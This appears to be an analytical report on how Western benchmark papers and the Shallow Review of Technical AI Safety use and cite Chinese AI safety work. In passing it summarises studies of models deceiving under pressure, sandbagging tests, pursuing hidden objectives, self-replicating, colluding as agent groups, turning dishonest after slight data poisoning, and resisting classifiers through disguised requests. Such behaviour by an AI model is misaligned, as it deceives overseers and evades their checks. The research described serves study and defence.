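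Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the report on the first round of tests, explains how the thresholds work. Analysts break each threat down into the environment the model operates in, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. They use this breakdown to set a red line, which is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome and serves as an early warning. In computer security, for example, the red line might be an attack that shuts down a hospital network, and the yellow line might be a model that can break into servers without help.

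| Zone | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

Under the rule for the red zone, a developer could withhold a model from the public but continue to train it, even if the danger came from the training itself.

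The first round covered 18 models, eight from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek and ten from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The laboratory first measured their general ability on 12 benchmarks, so that it could compare risk with capability. One of its tools for this was Inspect AI, which the British AI safety institute had built. It then tested the models in seven areas of risk:

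| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers, with or without human help | All below the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Fixing laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Yellow zone not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or models | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
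| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming aligned while pursuing a hidden objective | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Joint fraud by several agents | No zone assigned |

In its report, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that no model crossed a red line, though that result depends on where the red lines were set, which the laboratory had helped to decide. The laboratory was suitably cautious about biological and chemical risks, calling for detailed threat modelling before anyone makes stronger claims. It also warned that newer models had lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

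The laboratory gives collusion no zone because it treats collusion as a risk of the whole system, which a comparison of one model's capability and risk cannot capture. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied it separately in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, using a simulated social network and online marketplace. They compared malicious agents under a leader who assigned tasks with malicious agents that coordinated among themselves. The leaderless groups did more harm and adapted when the platform put warning labels on their posts. This is also a joint paper, since three of the seven authors list Shanghai AI Laboratory and the rest list only Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

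In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Version 1.5 has new tests in five of the seven areas, all except biological and chemical risks and collusion. It covers 13 models, eight of them from Chinese companies. The team stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, so its findings do not cover later releases.

To test cyber offence, the team expanded its own benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments. The easiest have a single known security flaw. In others, the model has to find the vulnerable machine among secure ones, carry out a multi-stage attack or get past active defences. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the project's web page, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.280, and the best Chinese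 model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. Claude scored 0.590 on single flaws but only 0.133 on multi-stage attacks. According to the page's text, every model failed against active defences, but its table shows a score of 0.333 for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1.

In the persuasion tests, the models changed the other party's opinion in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of attempts. Liu and colleagues describe the new runs as tests of models persuading other models, so these rates may not apply to people. They also used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36 per cent.

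A third set of experiments concerned "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a little bad data misbehaves in unrelated areas. Liu and colleagues found that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the data was enough to make models dishonest elsewhere. Reducing the proportion of bad examples improved honesty only slightly.

The team also studied agents that store memories and build their own tools as they work. Some of these agents learned unsafe shortcuts or reused dangerous tools, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers saw no clear decline in safety.

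Version 1.5 lists its authors on the front page, but the laboratory asks readers to cite both of its 2025 reports as "Shanghai AI Lab" and lists the contributors in a separate section. This makes it harder for anyone compiling an overview to attach names to the work.

### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory's other 2025 report describes an attempt to improve safety and capability together, following what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, which is a recommendation despite its name. According to *R²AI* (2025), safety and capability should rise together along the diagonal of a graph. Safety can briefly fall below the line, but a lasting shortfall increases the risk of catastrophic misalignment, while staying above the line may hold back innovation unnecessarily. The angle of the line depends on how one scales the axes, and there is no obvious way to decide how much safety equals a given amount of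 capability.

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters that takes text and images. The team turned it into a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Three other models, called verifiers, supplied much of the feedback during training:

- The safety verifier puts answers into six classes. One of these is "unnecessary refusal", so a model cannot score well just by refusing everything. Its training data included 45,000 examples that the team had generated and filtered, most of them combining text and images.
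- The value verifier judges answers "good" or "bad" in more than 70 kinds of ethical situation. Experts in the humanities and social sciences helped to draw up the list, and GPT-4o wrote the scenarios.
- The knowledge verifier favours answers that are both correct and confident. Ordinary training on correct answers also rewards lucky guesses, which this verifier is meant to discourage.

Training had four stages:

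1. The model imitated long examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them from more capable models.
2. Reinforcement learning improved its general ability, then worked on safety, values and general ability together. The team chose this order because models tend to forget safety when they later train on harder tasks.
3. A further round favoured shorter reasoning. The team had noticed that models often write harmful material in their reasoning even when the final answer is safe.
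4. The model learned to search for outside information and to report how confident it was.

The last stage uses an adjustable multiplier λ, as Safe RLHF does, but to balance accuracy against a minimum level of reliability:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}\, e^{\beta(\eta - U)}$$

U is the model's current reliability, η is the required level (the team set it at 0.9), and β controls the step size. If reliability is 0.7 and β is 1 (an invented value), λ grows by about 22 per cent.

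For helpfulness and harm, however, the team added several rewards together using similar fixed weights, the approach that did worse in the Safe RLHF experiments. Those experiments used different sources of feedback and a model a tenth the size of SafeWork-R1, so they do not show which approach is better for a model like it.

The safety results are strong. The table gives the percentage of satisfactory answers on four public tests:

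| Test | What it contains | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 |
| MSSBench | Questions whose safety depends on the image | 53.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| XSTest-Safe | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| SIUO | Harmless text and images that are risky together | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 |

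The laboratory advertises an average relative improvement in safety of 46.54 per cent. The average score in its table rises by 25.8 percentage points, or about 41 per cent of the starting score. About half of that rise comes from SIUO, where the base model was very weak. The laboratory also reports an average improvement of 13.45 per cent on seven tests of general ability, so the extra safety does not seem to have made the model less capable.

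The evidence on values is weaker. SafeWork-R1 has the best average, 64.9 against 55.5 for GPT-4o, but its lead comes from FLAMES, a set of hostile questions in Chinese. It scored 65.3 on that set, and no other model in the comparison reached 40. On M³oralBench, which tests moral judgement about images, it scored below all four American models at judging and classifying situations. Its score for responding to them fell from 75.7 to 70.9 during training.

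The laboratory also claims that the model has "safety aha moments". Researchers measured how much information the model's internal activity at each word contained about a safe reference answer. They found sudden peaks at words such as "avoid" and "remember", and concluded that safety had become part of how the model reasons. This evidence is suggestive at best, because safe answers contain many warnings. The activity at a warning word would probably resemble a safe answer whether or not the model had any deeper understanding.

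A separate method improves safety while the model is writing. At each step the model generates four possible continuations, and specialised scoring models rate them for safety, values and knowledge. Another component weights the ratings for each question. On a thousand of the laboratory's own test prompts, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. Accuracy on factual questions rose less, from 49.2 to 54.3 per cent. The laboratory suggests that safe refusals resemble one another, so they are easier to recognise than good factual answers. The laboratory's own verifier produced the safety scores, so an independent judge needs to confirm the improvement.

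### BAAI

None of these five Shanghai papers lists BAAI on its title page, so BAAI gets no credit for them, even as a joint contributor. It has little identifiable safety research in English, though some may be listed only under its researchers' university affiliations.

The institute's conferences and dialogues may well have more influence than another dataset would, but they don't provide anything a benchmark paper could use for testing or a method an agenda overview could describe.

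## How do Western benchmark and safety-classifier papers use this work?

Western groups use the Peking and Shanghai work mainly to test safety classifiers, the models that judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one such classifier, and seven of its eight authors list the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, as an affiliation. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes another, from IBM Research. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and all of its authors list American universities.

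*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the company Fastino Labs, presents a very small classifier. Its title page gives no location, so the paper is weaker evidence about Western practice.

A benchmark or safety-classifier paper can draw on earlier work for training data, a test set, a baseline (an existing method to compare with the new one) or a taxonomy of harm.

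| Use | Who took what |
|---|---|
| Test set | Rao and colleagues, Padhi and colleagues and Zaratiana and colleagues: BeaverTails and SafeRLHF |
| Baseline | Rao and colleagues: BeaverDam and MD-Judge; Xie and colleagues: MD-Judge |
| Training data | None of the four papers |
| Harm taxonomy | None of the three papers from 2024 |

"SafeRLHF" here means a test set, which Padhi and colleagues identify as part of PKU-SafeRLHF, not the training method. BeaverDam is a classifier that the Peking team trained on BeaverTails, and MD-Judge is the classifier from SALAD-Bench.

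All four papers use something from the two groups, which supports the first half of the claim. But the sample is small and comes from the part of the field that has most use for labelled answers. It also provides little evidence about three of the seven works. The 2024 papers appeared before Shanghai AI Laboratory published its risk framework and SafeWork-R1. Zaratiana and colleagues could have cited both, along with "Language Models Resist Alignment", but cited none of the three. However, a paper about filtering chatbot answers has no obvious reason to cite a theory of fine-tuning or a plan for managing extreme risks.

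### WildGuard's results on the Peking data

WildGuard classifies whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 86,759 examples. They generated most of these with language models and took others from Anthropic's public data and from logs of real conversations.

They tested its judgement of answers on four public test sets, two of them from Peking University. The test portion of BeaverTails has about 33,400 question-answer pairs. To keep costs down, the team used 3,021 of them, of which 1,733 were harmful. From SafeRLHF they chose 1,000 prompts that each had one safe and one unsafe answer, so a classifier can't do well on this set just by reacting to alarming questions.

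The table gives F1 scores as percentages. HarmBench is a test from another group, and the last column is the answer portion of Ai2's own test.

| Classifier | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmBench | Ai2's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 72.1 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| MD-Judge | 86.7 | 64.7 | 81.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4 | 86.1 | 67.9 | 86.1 | 77.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 64.2 | 86.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.8 | 51.6 | 77.8 | 66.5 |
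| OpenAI's moderation tool | 15.7 | 10.1 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

BeaverDam has the best scores on both of the Peking team's test sets but does much worse elsewhere. It seems to have learned its makers' definition of harm very well, but not how to recognise harm in other kinds of material. MD-Judge was also trained partly on BeaverTails, which explains part of its 86.7 score. But it still scores well on the other tests, and it beat WildGuard on Ai2's test. Rao and colleagues acknowledge MD-Judge as the only exception to their claim that WildGuard substantially outperforms existing open tools.

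MD-Judge did less well in a simulation of ordinary use. The team attacked a chatbot with disguised harmful requests, using different classifiers to block bad exchanges. Without a filter, 79.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. MD-Judge cut this to 25.7 per cent and WildGuard to 2.4 per cent. MD-Judge also made the chatbot refuse more harmless requests, 4.4 per cent against WildGuard's 0.4. WildGuard had the advantages that it can classify a request separately from the answer and that its makers had trained it on similar disguised requests.

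The SafeRLHF scores are low for every classifier. F1 combines precision (P), which false alarms reduce, with recall (R), which missed cases reduce:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Half of the SafeRLHF answers are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7 per cent. Only BeaverDam and GPT-4 scored higher. On BeaverTails, where 57 per cent of the answers are harmful, flagging everything would score 72.9, slightly more than Llama Guard 2. A lower-scoring classifier can still be valuable if it flags few answers but is nearly always right, and F1 does not count the safe answers it correctly lets through. Even so, either the SafeRLHF answers are hard to judge or the classifiers' standard of harm differs from that of the Peking annotators.

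OpenAI's score agrees with the Peking team's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the moderation tool caught only 5 per cent of unsafe pairs. A tool that caught 5 per cent and made few false alarms would have an F1 of about 10. The American result therefore gives some outside support to a finding that could have looked biased because the team used its own dataset.

The paper gives GPT-4's score on BeaverTails as 86.1 in the main results and 83.0 in the appendix. GPT-4's reported average fits the lower score, but the claim that WildGuard beat GPT-4 on two of the four tests fits the higher one. If 83.0 is correct, WildGuard also beat GPT-4 on BeaverTails.

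### Later papers with the same test sets

Padhi and colleagues looked for public datasets that differed from their training data. They counted an answer as harmful if the dataset's categories marked it as unsafe, so they accepted the Peking team's definition of harm for the test. Their larger, eight-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 on BeaverTails and 78.0 on SafeRLHF. Their BeaverTails sample has 1,288 harmless and 1,733 harmful answers, the same numbers as Ai2's, so IBM probably reused Ai2's selection.

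GLiGuard, a classifier with only 0.3 billion parameters, assigns labels directly instead of writing out a verdict word by word, which makes it up to 16 times faster than the larger classifiers in the paper's comparison. Zaratiana and colleagues report scores of 81.1 on BeaverTails, a few points below the best in the comparison, and 84.5 on SafeRLHF, where the next best classifier scored 70.5.

That 14-point lead deserves some suspicion, because SafeRLHF scores vary a great deal from paper to paper. *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on an Arabic moderation filter, also reports results for Llama Guard 2:

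| Llama Guard 2 as tested by | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 71.8 | 51.6 |
| Padhi and colleagues | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| *FanarGuard* | 73 | 88 |

The same classifier gets a mediocre SafeRLHF score in one paper and an excellent one in another. Differences in prompting may have contributed, but its BeaverTails scores barely changed, so the teams more likely selected different SafeRLHF answers or converted the labels differently. The GLiGuard paper reports 64.2 on SafeRLHF and 84.4 on BeaverTails for WildGuard, the same scores Ai2 had published. If the paper reused Ai2's scores and tested its own model on a different selection of answers, GLiGuard's lead on SafeRLHF means very little.

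### SORRY-Bench and the Shanghai classifier

Xie and colleagues drew more on work from Shanghai than on work from Peking University. Their benchmark has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and they needed an efficient way to decide whether a model had complied. They collected about 7,000 human judgements, using some to train small judge models and the rest to compare judges.

They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 100 per cent for perfect agreement. People marked about 70 per cent of the answers as refusals, so a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would be right about 70 per cent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

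On SORRY-Bench, the Shanghai classifier MD-Judge had a kappa of 36.0 per cent, slightly below the 37.3 for a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". WildGuard had 60.6, and a Mistral-7B judge that the SORRY-Bench team trained on its own data had 81.0. MD-Judge was trained to detect harm, while SORRY-Bench measures whether a model did what the user wanted, so the low score is not strong evidence against the classifier. For example, a sensible answer to a request for legal advice counts as compliance in SORRY-Bench, but most people would not call it harmful.

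The paper also compares its results with those of other benchmarks, including SALAD-Bench, which sometimes ranks the models' safety differently. In SORRY-Bench, a version of Mistral-7B complied with 67 per cent of the requests and Vicuna-7B with 35 per cent. On SALAD-Bench's base questions, Mistral gave unsafe answers 20 per cent of the time and Vicuna 56 per cent. A researcher who relied on only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model, which is a good reason to cite both.

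Xie and colleagues do not cite BeaverTails. They include SALAD-Bench in their survey of existing tests, but it is not among the earlier datasets whose categories they merged into their own taxonomy. Western benchmark papers do not always cite the best-known Chinese work on their subject.

### Training data and harm categories

The three Western papers and GLiGuard took no training data from the two groups. The Peking datasets' non-commercial licence may be one reason, but Ai2 is a non-profit and also made its own data. Ai2 wanted examples of disguised requests and of refusals. Rao and colleagues complain that BeaverTails and SALAD-Bench have too few disguised attacks and no requests from real users.

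Other papers do train on the Peking data, but they are evidence of how it is used generally, not of what Western groups do. *ThinkGuard* (2025) trains a classifier that explains its decisions, mainly using BeaverTails. Language models write critiques justifying the dataset's human safety labels, and the classifier learns from both the labels and the critiques. BeaverTails is also one of its test sets, so the classifier has the same advantage as BeaverDam in that part of the evaluation.

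*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) comes closer to the team's methods. Like Safe RLHF, it deals with conflicting goals in training. Models that are poor at answering questions first learn from BeaverTails examples. The Peking team's reward and cost models then score the finished models for helpfulness and harm. A further comparison uses GPT-5.1 as the judge, with the instructions that Safe RLHF gave to GPT-4.

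The harm categories have also been reused on their own. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model that can follow different safety policies. It uses the 14 BeaverTails categories, manually rewritten to fit its policy template.

*CourtGuard* (2026), which also tests a system that adapts to different policies, discusses the BeaverTails definition of harm in more detail than any of the Western papers. BeaverTails judges the question and answer together, whereas many other datasets would treat the intention behind the question as a safety problem regardless of the answer. The paper reports changing some labels to fit a single policy and attributes most of the changes to this difference or to mismatched categories. It also notes that the original annotators sometimes disagreed about what was safe, so some cases were already borderline.

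### Data without the research programme

None of the four papers in the first table discusses what the Peking or Shanghai group is trying to achieve. Zaratiana and colleagues describe BeaverTails in a clause, as a large dataset of ranked prompt-response pairs. The Ai2 and IBM papers each give it a short paragraph on where the prompts came from, which model wrote the answers and what the harm categories are. Xie and colleagues mention Safe RLHF once, in parentheses with three other papers, as an example of aligning models through people's preferences. This mention counts as a citation in support, one of the four degrees of notice.

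The GLiGuard paper shows the separation most clearly. Its related-work section lists the main ways of training a model to behave safely: reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimization (a simpler method that trains on preferences without a reward model), and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. The list omits Safe RLHF, although the paper tests its classifier on data from the team behind Safe RLHF.

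These papers treat Western test sets in the same way, so this is not a slight against Chinese researchers. Rao and colleagues say that HarmBench has 602 prompt-response pairs for judging answers and that many of its prompts come from automatic jailbreak methods, but they don't discuss the research programme behind it either. A reader choosing a classifier needs to know what each test contains and has little use for its makers' plans.

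Papers sometimes use a work for reasons unrelated to safety. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares a new detector with four existing classifiers, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's MD-Judge. The paper uses MD-Judge partly because it is built on Mistral-7B, which is from the same family as one of the models in the study.

### Why a free dataset keeps gathering citations

*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open safety datasets, found that people testing models used only a small fraction of the many datasets available, and that their choice of tests was highly idiosyncratic. Repeated use of BeaverTails is therefore an achievement, but it doesn't necessarily mean that each team compared the alternatives and preferred it.

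Free labels save money, though perhaps less than expected. Ai2 paid its annotators $4,305, mostly to label a test set of 1,725 question-answer pairs. At the same cost per pair, the 3,021 BeaverTails pairs would have cost about $7,500, which an American institute or IBM could easily afford.

The bigger attraction is probably comparability, since a dozen classifiers already have published scores on BeaverTails and a team's own newly labeled test would have none. After Ai2 published its results, IBM used the same two Peking test sets with the same sample sizes, and Zaratiana and colleagues say they follow Ai2's scoring protocol. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a small network that looks for harm in a model's internal activity. It reports an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails and, for comparison, reprints Ai2's scores for other classifiers, including the doubtful 86.1 for GPT-4 that Ai2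 had published two years earlier.

Each new paper that uses the dataset makes it more awkward for the next one to leave it out, so many of these citations may go back to one American team's choice of tests in 2024. Even critics have reason to keep using the data, as Rao and colleagues did after complaining about its gaps.

Raw citation counts are a poor guide to influence because they give every citing paper equal weight. Rao and colleagues describe BeaverTails, test on it and compare against its classifier, while Xie and colleagues mention Safe RLHF in parentheses. An index such as Google Scholar would count each as one citation. The totals also include the Peking team's citations of its own earlier papers, and they don't show where the citing authors work.

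Citations can also credit the wrong paper for a dataset. Padhi and colleagues cite the Safe RLHF paper as the source of their SafeRLHF test set, and *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* cites it for PKU-SafeRLHF. Zaratiana and colleagues cite the separate PKU-SafeRLHF paper. The citation count for Safe RLHF therefore overstates interest in its training method, because it includes papers that used only the data, while the count for PKU-SafeRLHF misses some of the dataset's users.

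## What does the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety list, and how does it choose?

None of the seven test cases appears among the titles in the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, which has about 800 links. It does include another paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The absence of the seven seems to support the second half of the claim, but only two of them came out in the period this edition covers, and the compilers dropped most of the papers they collected. The other five came out in the periods covered by the 2023 and 2024 editions, which were much smaller.

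### China in the 2025 edition

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers China mainly in an entry under "Labs", a section on very large companies. The entry compares models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Baidu, Z and MiniMax with one another and with Western models, and mentions ByteDance's research. It says that Chinese companies often make no attempt at safety and release their models' parameters as soon as training ends. The only other comment on safety is that MiniMax's M2 did fine on one very basic red-team test. Academic work gets a single sentence, "The (academic) Chinese AI safety scene is however also growing", which names no researchers, institutions or papers.

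OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have much fuller entries than China does. Each lists the company's safety teams, some of the people, published criticism and the company's framework for managing risk. Anthropic's entry also has 21 outputs and OpenAI's has 13, while the China and xAI entries have none. The comparison is a little unfair to the compilers, because Shanghai AI Laboratory is not a company. But the laboratory had published a similar risk framework in July 2025, four months before the edition's cut-off date, and nothing in the China entry suggests that any Chinese organisation had one.

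The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, in which Peking University is a partner, appears once in the review, as an unexplained "see also" under "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". That entry is about AE Studio, a company that looks for good alignment ideas that others have overlooked.

Two other references to China are easy to miss because they are in the funding lines. The entry on tests for biological and chemical weapons knowledge lists Peking University, alongside Yale, among its academic funders. The entry on deception tests lists the NSFC, the usual abbreviation for the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

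The compilers also seem to know the Peking team's survey. *Methodology* lists 18 other reviews and maps of the field, ending with "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey". The list gives no author, but this is almost certainly the 2025 journal version of the survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. The linked survey includes the team's own methods in its account of the field, but the Shallow Review itself describes none of them.

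### The Chinese papers it does list

The clearest counterexample is "When Autonomy Goes Rogue", the study of collusion among AI agents by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The review includes it among 12 outputs under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" and gives its title and lead author, Qibing Ren. None of its authors lists a Western affiliation, so the compilers can't have noticed it through a Western co-author.

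The count of one paper is a minimum, because the review gives authors' names without their institutions. The website has fuller author lists than the forum post, but it doesn't give institutions either. For instance, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists all four authors for "Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight", where the post has only "Joshua Engels et al." A proper count would require checking the title page of each paper.

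Several papers could change the count considerably:

- "When Thinking LLMs Lie", on how deception shows up inside reasoning models
- "Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization", which the review lists under two headings
- "Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization", led by Wei Yao
- two papers led by Xueru Wen, one on evaluating reward models and the other on supervising AI systems that outperform people

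The entry on weak-to-strong generalization, the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, has only four outputs, and two of them are on this list. If both are Chinese-affiliated, Chinese institutions contributed to half of that entry. This would weaken any suggestion that the compilers avoid Chinese work in general. It would be weaker evidence about the Peking and Shanghai safety groups, whose work could still be missing.

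None of the seven test cases appears among the titles in the copy of the 2025 post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. However, that copy is missing some titles. Its entry on self-replication tests gives a count of three outputs but no titles, so one of them could in principle be a Shanghai report. The lists of researchers are more complete, and none includes Yaodong Yang, Jiaming Ji or Jing Shao.

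Neither group has its own heading. The compilers say they made the 2025 agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so most headings now describe a method, and a university team would not normally have one to itself. Some small programmes still have their own headings, however. "Brainlike-AGI Safety" is essentially the programme of one researcher, Steve Byrnes, and the compilers estimate that one to five people work on it. They estimate that three people work on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a mathematical programme associated with Vanessa Kosoy.

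### Which edition could have listed each work?

Each edition covers roughly the year before it. The 2025 edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, "with a few exceptions". The account technicalities posts the reviews on LessWrong, and its archive there lists the 2024 edition under 29 December 2024 and the appendices to the first edition under 27 November 2023.

| Edition | Approximate number of links | Test cases from that period |
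|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails |
| 2024 | 300 | PKU-SafeRLHF, "Language Models Resist Alignment", SALAD-Bench |
| 2025 | 800 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, SafeWork-R1 |

Counting all seven as omissions from the 2025 edition would therefore more than triple the number of works it could have missed. The Peking team was also at a disadvantage because its datasets, which Western classifier papers use most, came out while the review was still small and before the compilers had built a systematic search.

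The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, covered "live agendas", meaning programmes that people were actively pursuing. Gavin wrote that he had wanted to cover only technical alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations. He widened the scope to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most tasks. The review had about 200 links for the whole field, so a new dataset or training method would have had a modest chance of inclusion wherever it came from.

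For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the compilers searched conferences and the preprint server arXiv for work that had not appeared on LessWrong or its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. They wrote that their list was not exhaustive, "particularly for academic work which is unindexed and hard to discover", and that people who don't post on the forums had become hard to find as parts of AI safety became mainstream. They gave the example of a paper from ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, that cited only the leading AI companies. Following references from one paper to the next does not work well when two groups of researchers hardly cite each other.

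The 2024 edition lists HarmBench, a Western test for harmful output, in its entries on both evaluations and red-teaming. WildGuard, the Allen Institute's classifier, is among the red-teaming outputs. SALAD-Bench is in neither entry, although it came out in the same year, covers the same subject and includes a classifier that competes with WildGuard. A compiler who read the WildGuard paper as far as its results would have come across the Shanghai classifier and both Peking test sets.

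This is the best evidence in the Shallow Review for the claim, but it involves very few papers. SORRY-Bench and Granite Guardian, Western papers from the same year on similar subjects, are also missing from those entries. PKU-SafeRLHF and "Language Models Resist Alignment" appear neither there nor under "iterative alignment", where work on human feedback belongs. So from four Western papers and three Chinese ones, the compilers chose two, HarmBench and WildGuard, both Western. A random choice of two from the seven would give two Western papers about 29 per cent of the time, so the result could easily be luck.

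The 2024 iterative alignment entry also includes ProgressGym, which appears to be a project of the Peking University team. If so, that edition listed work by the team that is much less familiar to makers of safety classifiers than BeaverTails. That would be odd if the compilers were excluding the team on purpose.

### How a paper gets in

The procedure for the 2025 edition had several stages:

1. The compilers gathered links. They took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. They added all posts on the Alignment Forum, all LessWrong posts under the heading "AI", link collections kept by four people, and whatever they found on Twitter and on conference and workshop pages.
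2. A language model filtered the links for relevance and suggested an agenda for each.
3. The compilers went through the remaining links by hand, reclassified them and added many more.
4. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent around two hours on each entry.
5. Ten friends in AI safety read a draft of about 80 pages. The compilers then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

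In the first stage, every paper by the 120 or so researchers the compilers already follow becomes a candidate, whatever words it uses. A paper by anyone else becomes a candidate only if it contains one of three phrases or someone notices it. *Methodology* does not name the 120, so it is unclear whether any of them works in China.

Wording matters a good deal for everyone else. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both have "safety alignment" in their subtitles, which matches neither "AI safety" nor "AI alignment". The title "Language Models Resist Alignment" matches neither phrase either, though the abstract of a paper like this could still match. However, the compilers' own summary of what changed in 2025 describes the arXiv search as one on the single word "alignment", which would have caught all three titles. That search also returned papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated subject, which the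 compilers had to remove. All three works predate the 2025 window, so the wording can't explain their absence from that edition, but it shows how easily a search for exact phrases could miss the next paper from the same team.

Any forum post under the right heading automatically becomes a candidate, whereas a long technical report from Shanghai becomes one only if its abstract contains the right phrase or it appears on somebody's list of links. "No-self as an alignment target", a post by the LessWrong user Milan W, is one of 11 outputs in the entry on written rules for model behaviour. Western academics who never post on LessWrong face the same disadvantage as the Shanghai researchers.

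The second and third stages remove most of what the first collects. The compilers mention more than 2,000 links in the raw collection in one place and 3,300 candidates in another. About 700 were included, or roughly 21 to 35 per cent. The compilers set the language model to filter conservatively but acknowledge that it made "systematic omissions". They don't say what kind of paper it tended to omit.

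The review also covers some parts of the field much more densely than others. The compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, but they list only 18 outputs under the headings for work during and after pre-training, or at most one for every 28 people. They list six outputs for the three people working on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda. Most Western work related to Safe RLHF is also in the thinly covered part. The 2024 edition even calls iterative alignment a "non-agenda", something that most of the industry does anyway and that doesn't need to be mapped.

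### SafeWork-R1 and the risk framework

SafeWork-R1 and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework are the only test cases that the 2025 edition could reasonably have included, but it lists neither. Their titles contain none of the three search phrases, but that can't fully explain the omission, because the edition includes "When Autonomy Goes Rogue", whose title doesn't contain them either. The compilers are also unlikely to have excluded the two reports for naming an institution as author, since they credit other outputs simply to OpenAI or to the Anthropic Alignment Science Team.

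The review's scope better explains the framework's omission. The compilers exclude misuse, policy, general capability tests and "technical policy" such as standards, and a document on when developers should suspend a model could easily count as policy. But they did not apply the rule very strictly, since they list OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework as an output.

The tests that accompany the framework are harder to rule out. They cover seven areas of risk, five of which correspond to headings in the review. The output counts in this table come from the forum post and from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025), the website's summary of its evaluation agendas.

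| Area in the Shanghai tests | Nearest heading in the review | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | WMD evals | 6 |
| Strategic deception and scheming | AI deception evals | 13 |
| | AI scheming evals | 7 |
| | Sandbagging evals | 9 |
| Uncontrolled AI research | AI deception evals | 13 |
| Self-replication | Self-replication evals | 3 |
| Collusion | Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 |
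| Persuasion and manipulation | None of its own | |
| Cyber offence | None of its own | |

The Shanghai team measured "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test, as part of strategic deception. Its tests on uncontrolled AI research were about hidden objectives, which the review puts under deception. The team's report covers all these tests on 18 models and would have fit under several headings, just as the compilers list the joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI under both companies and again under red-teaming.

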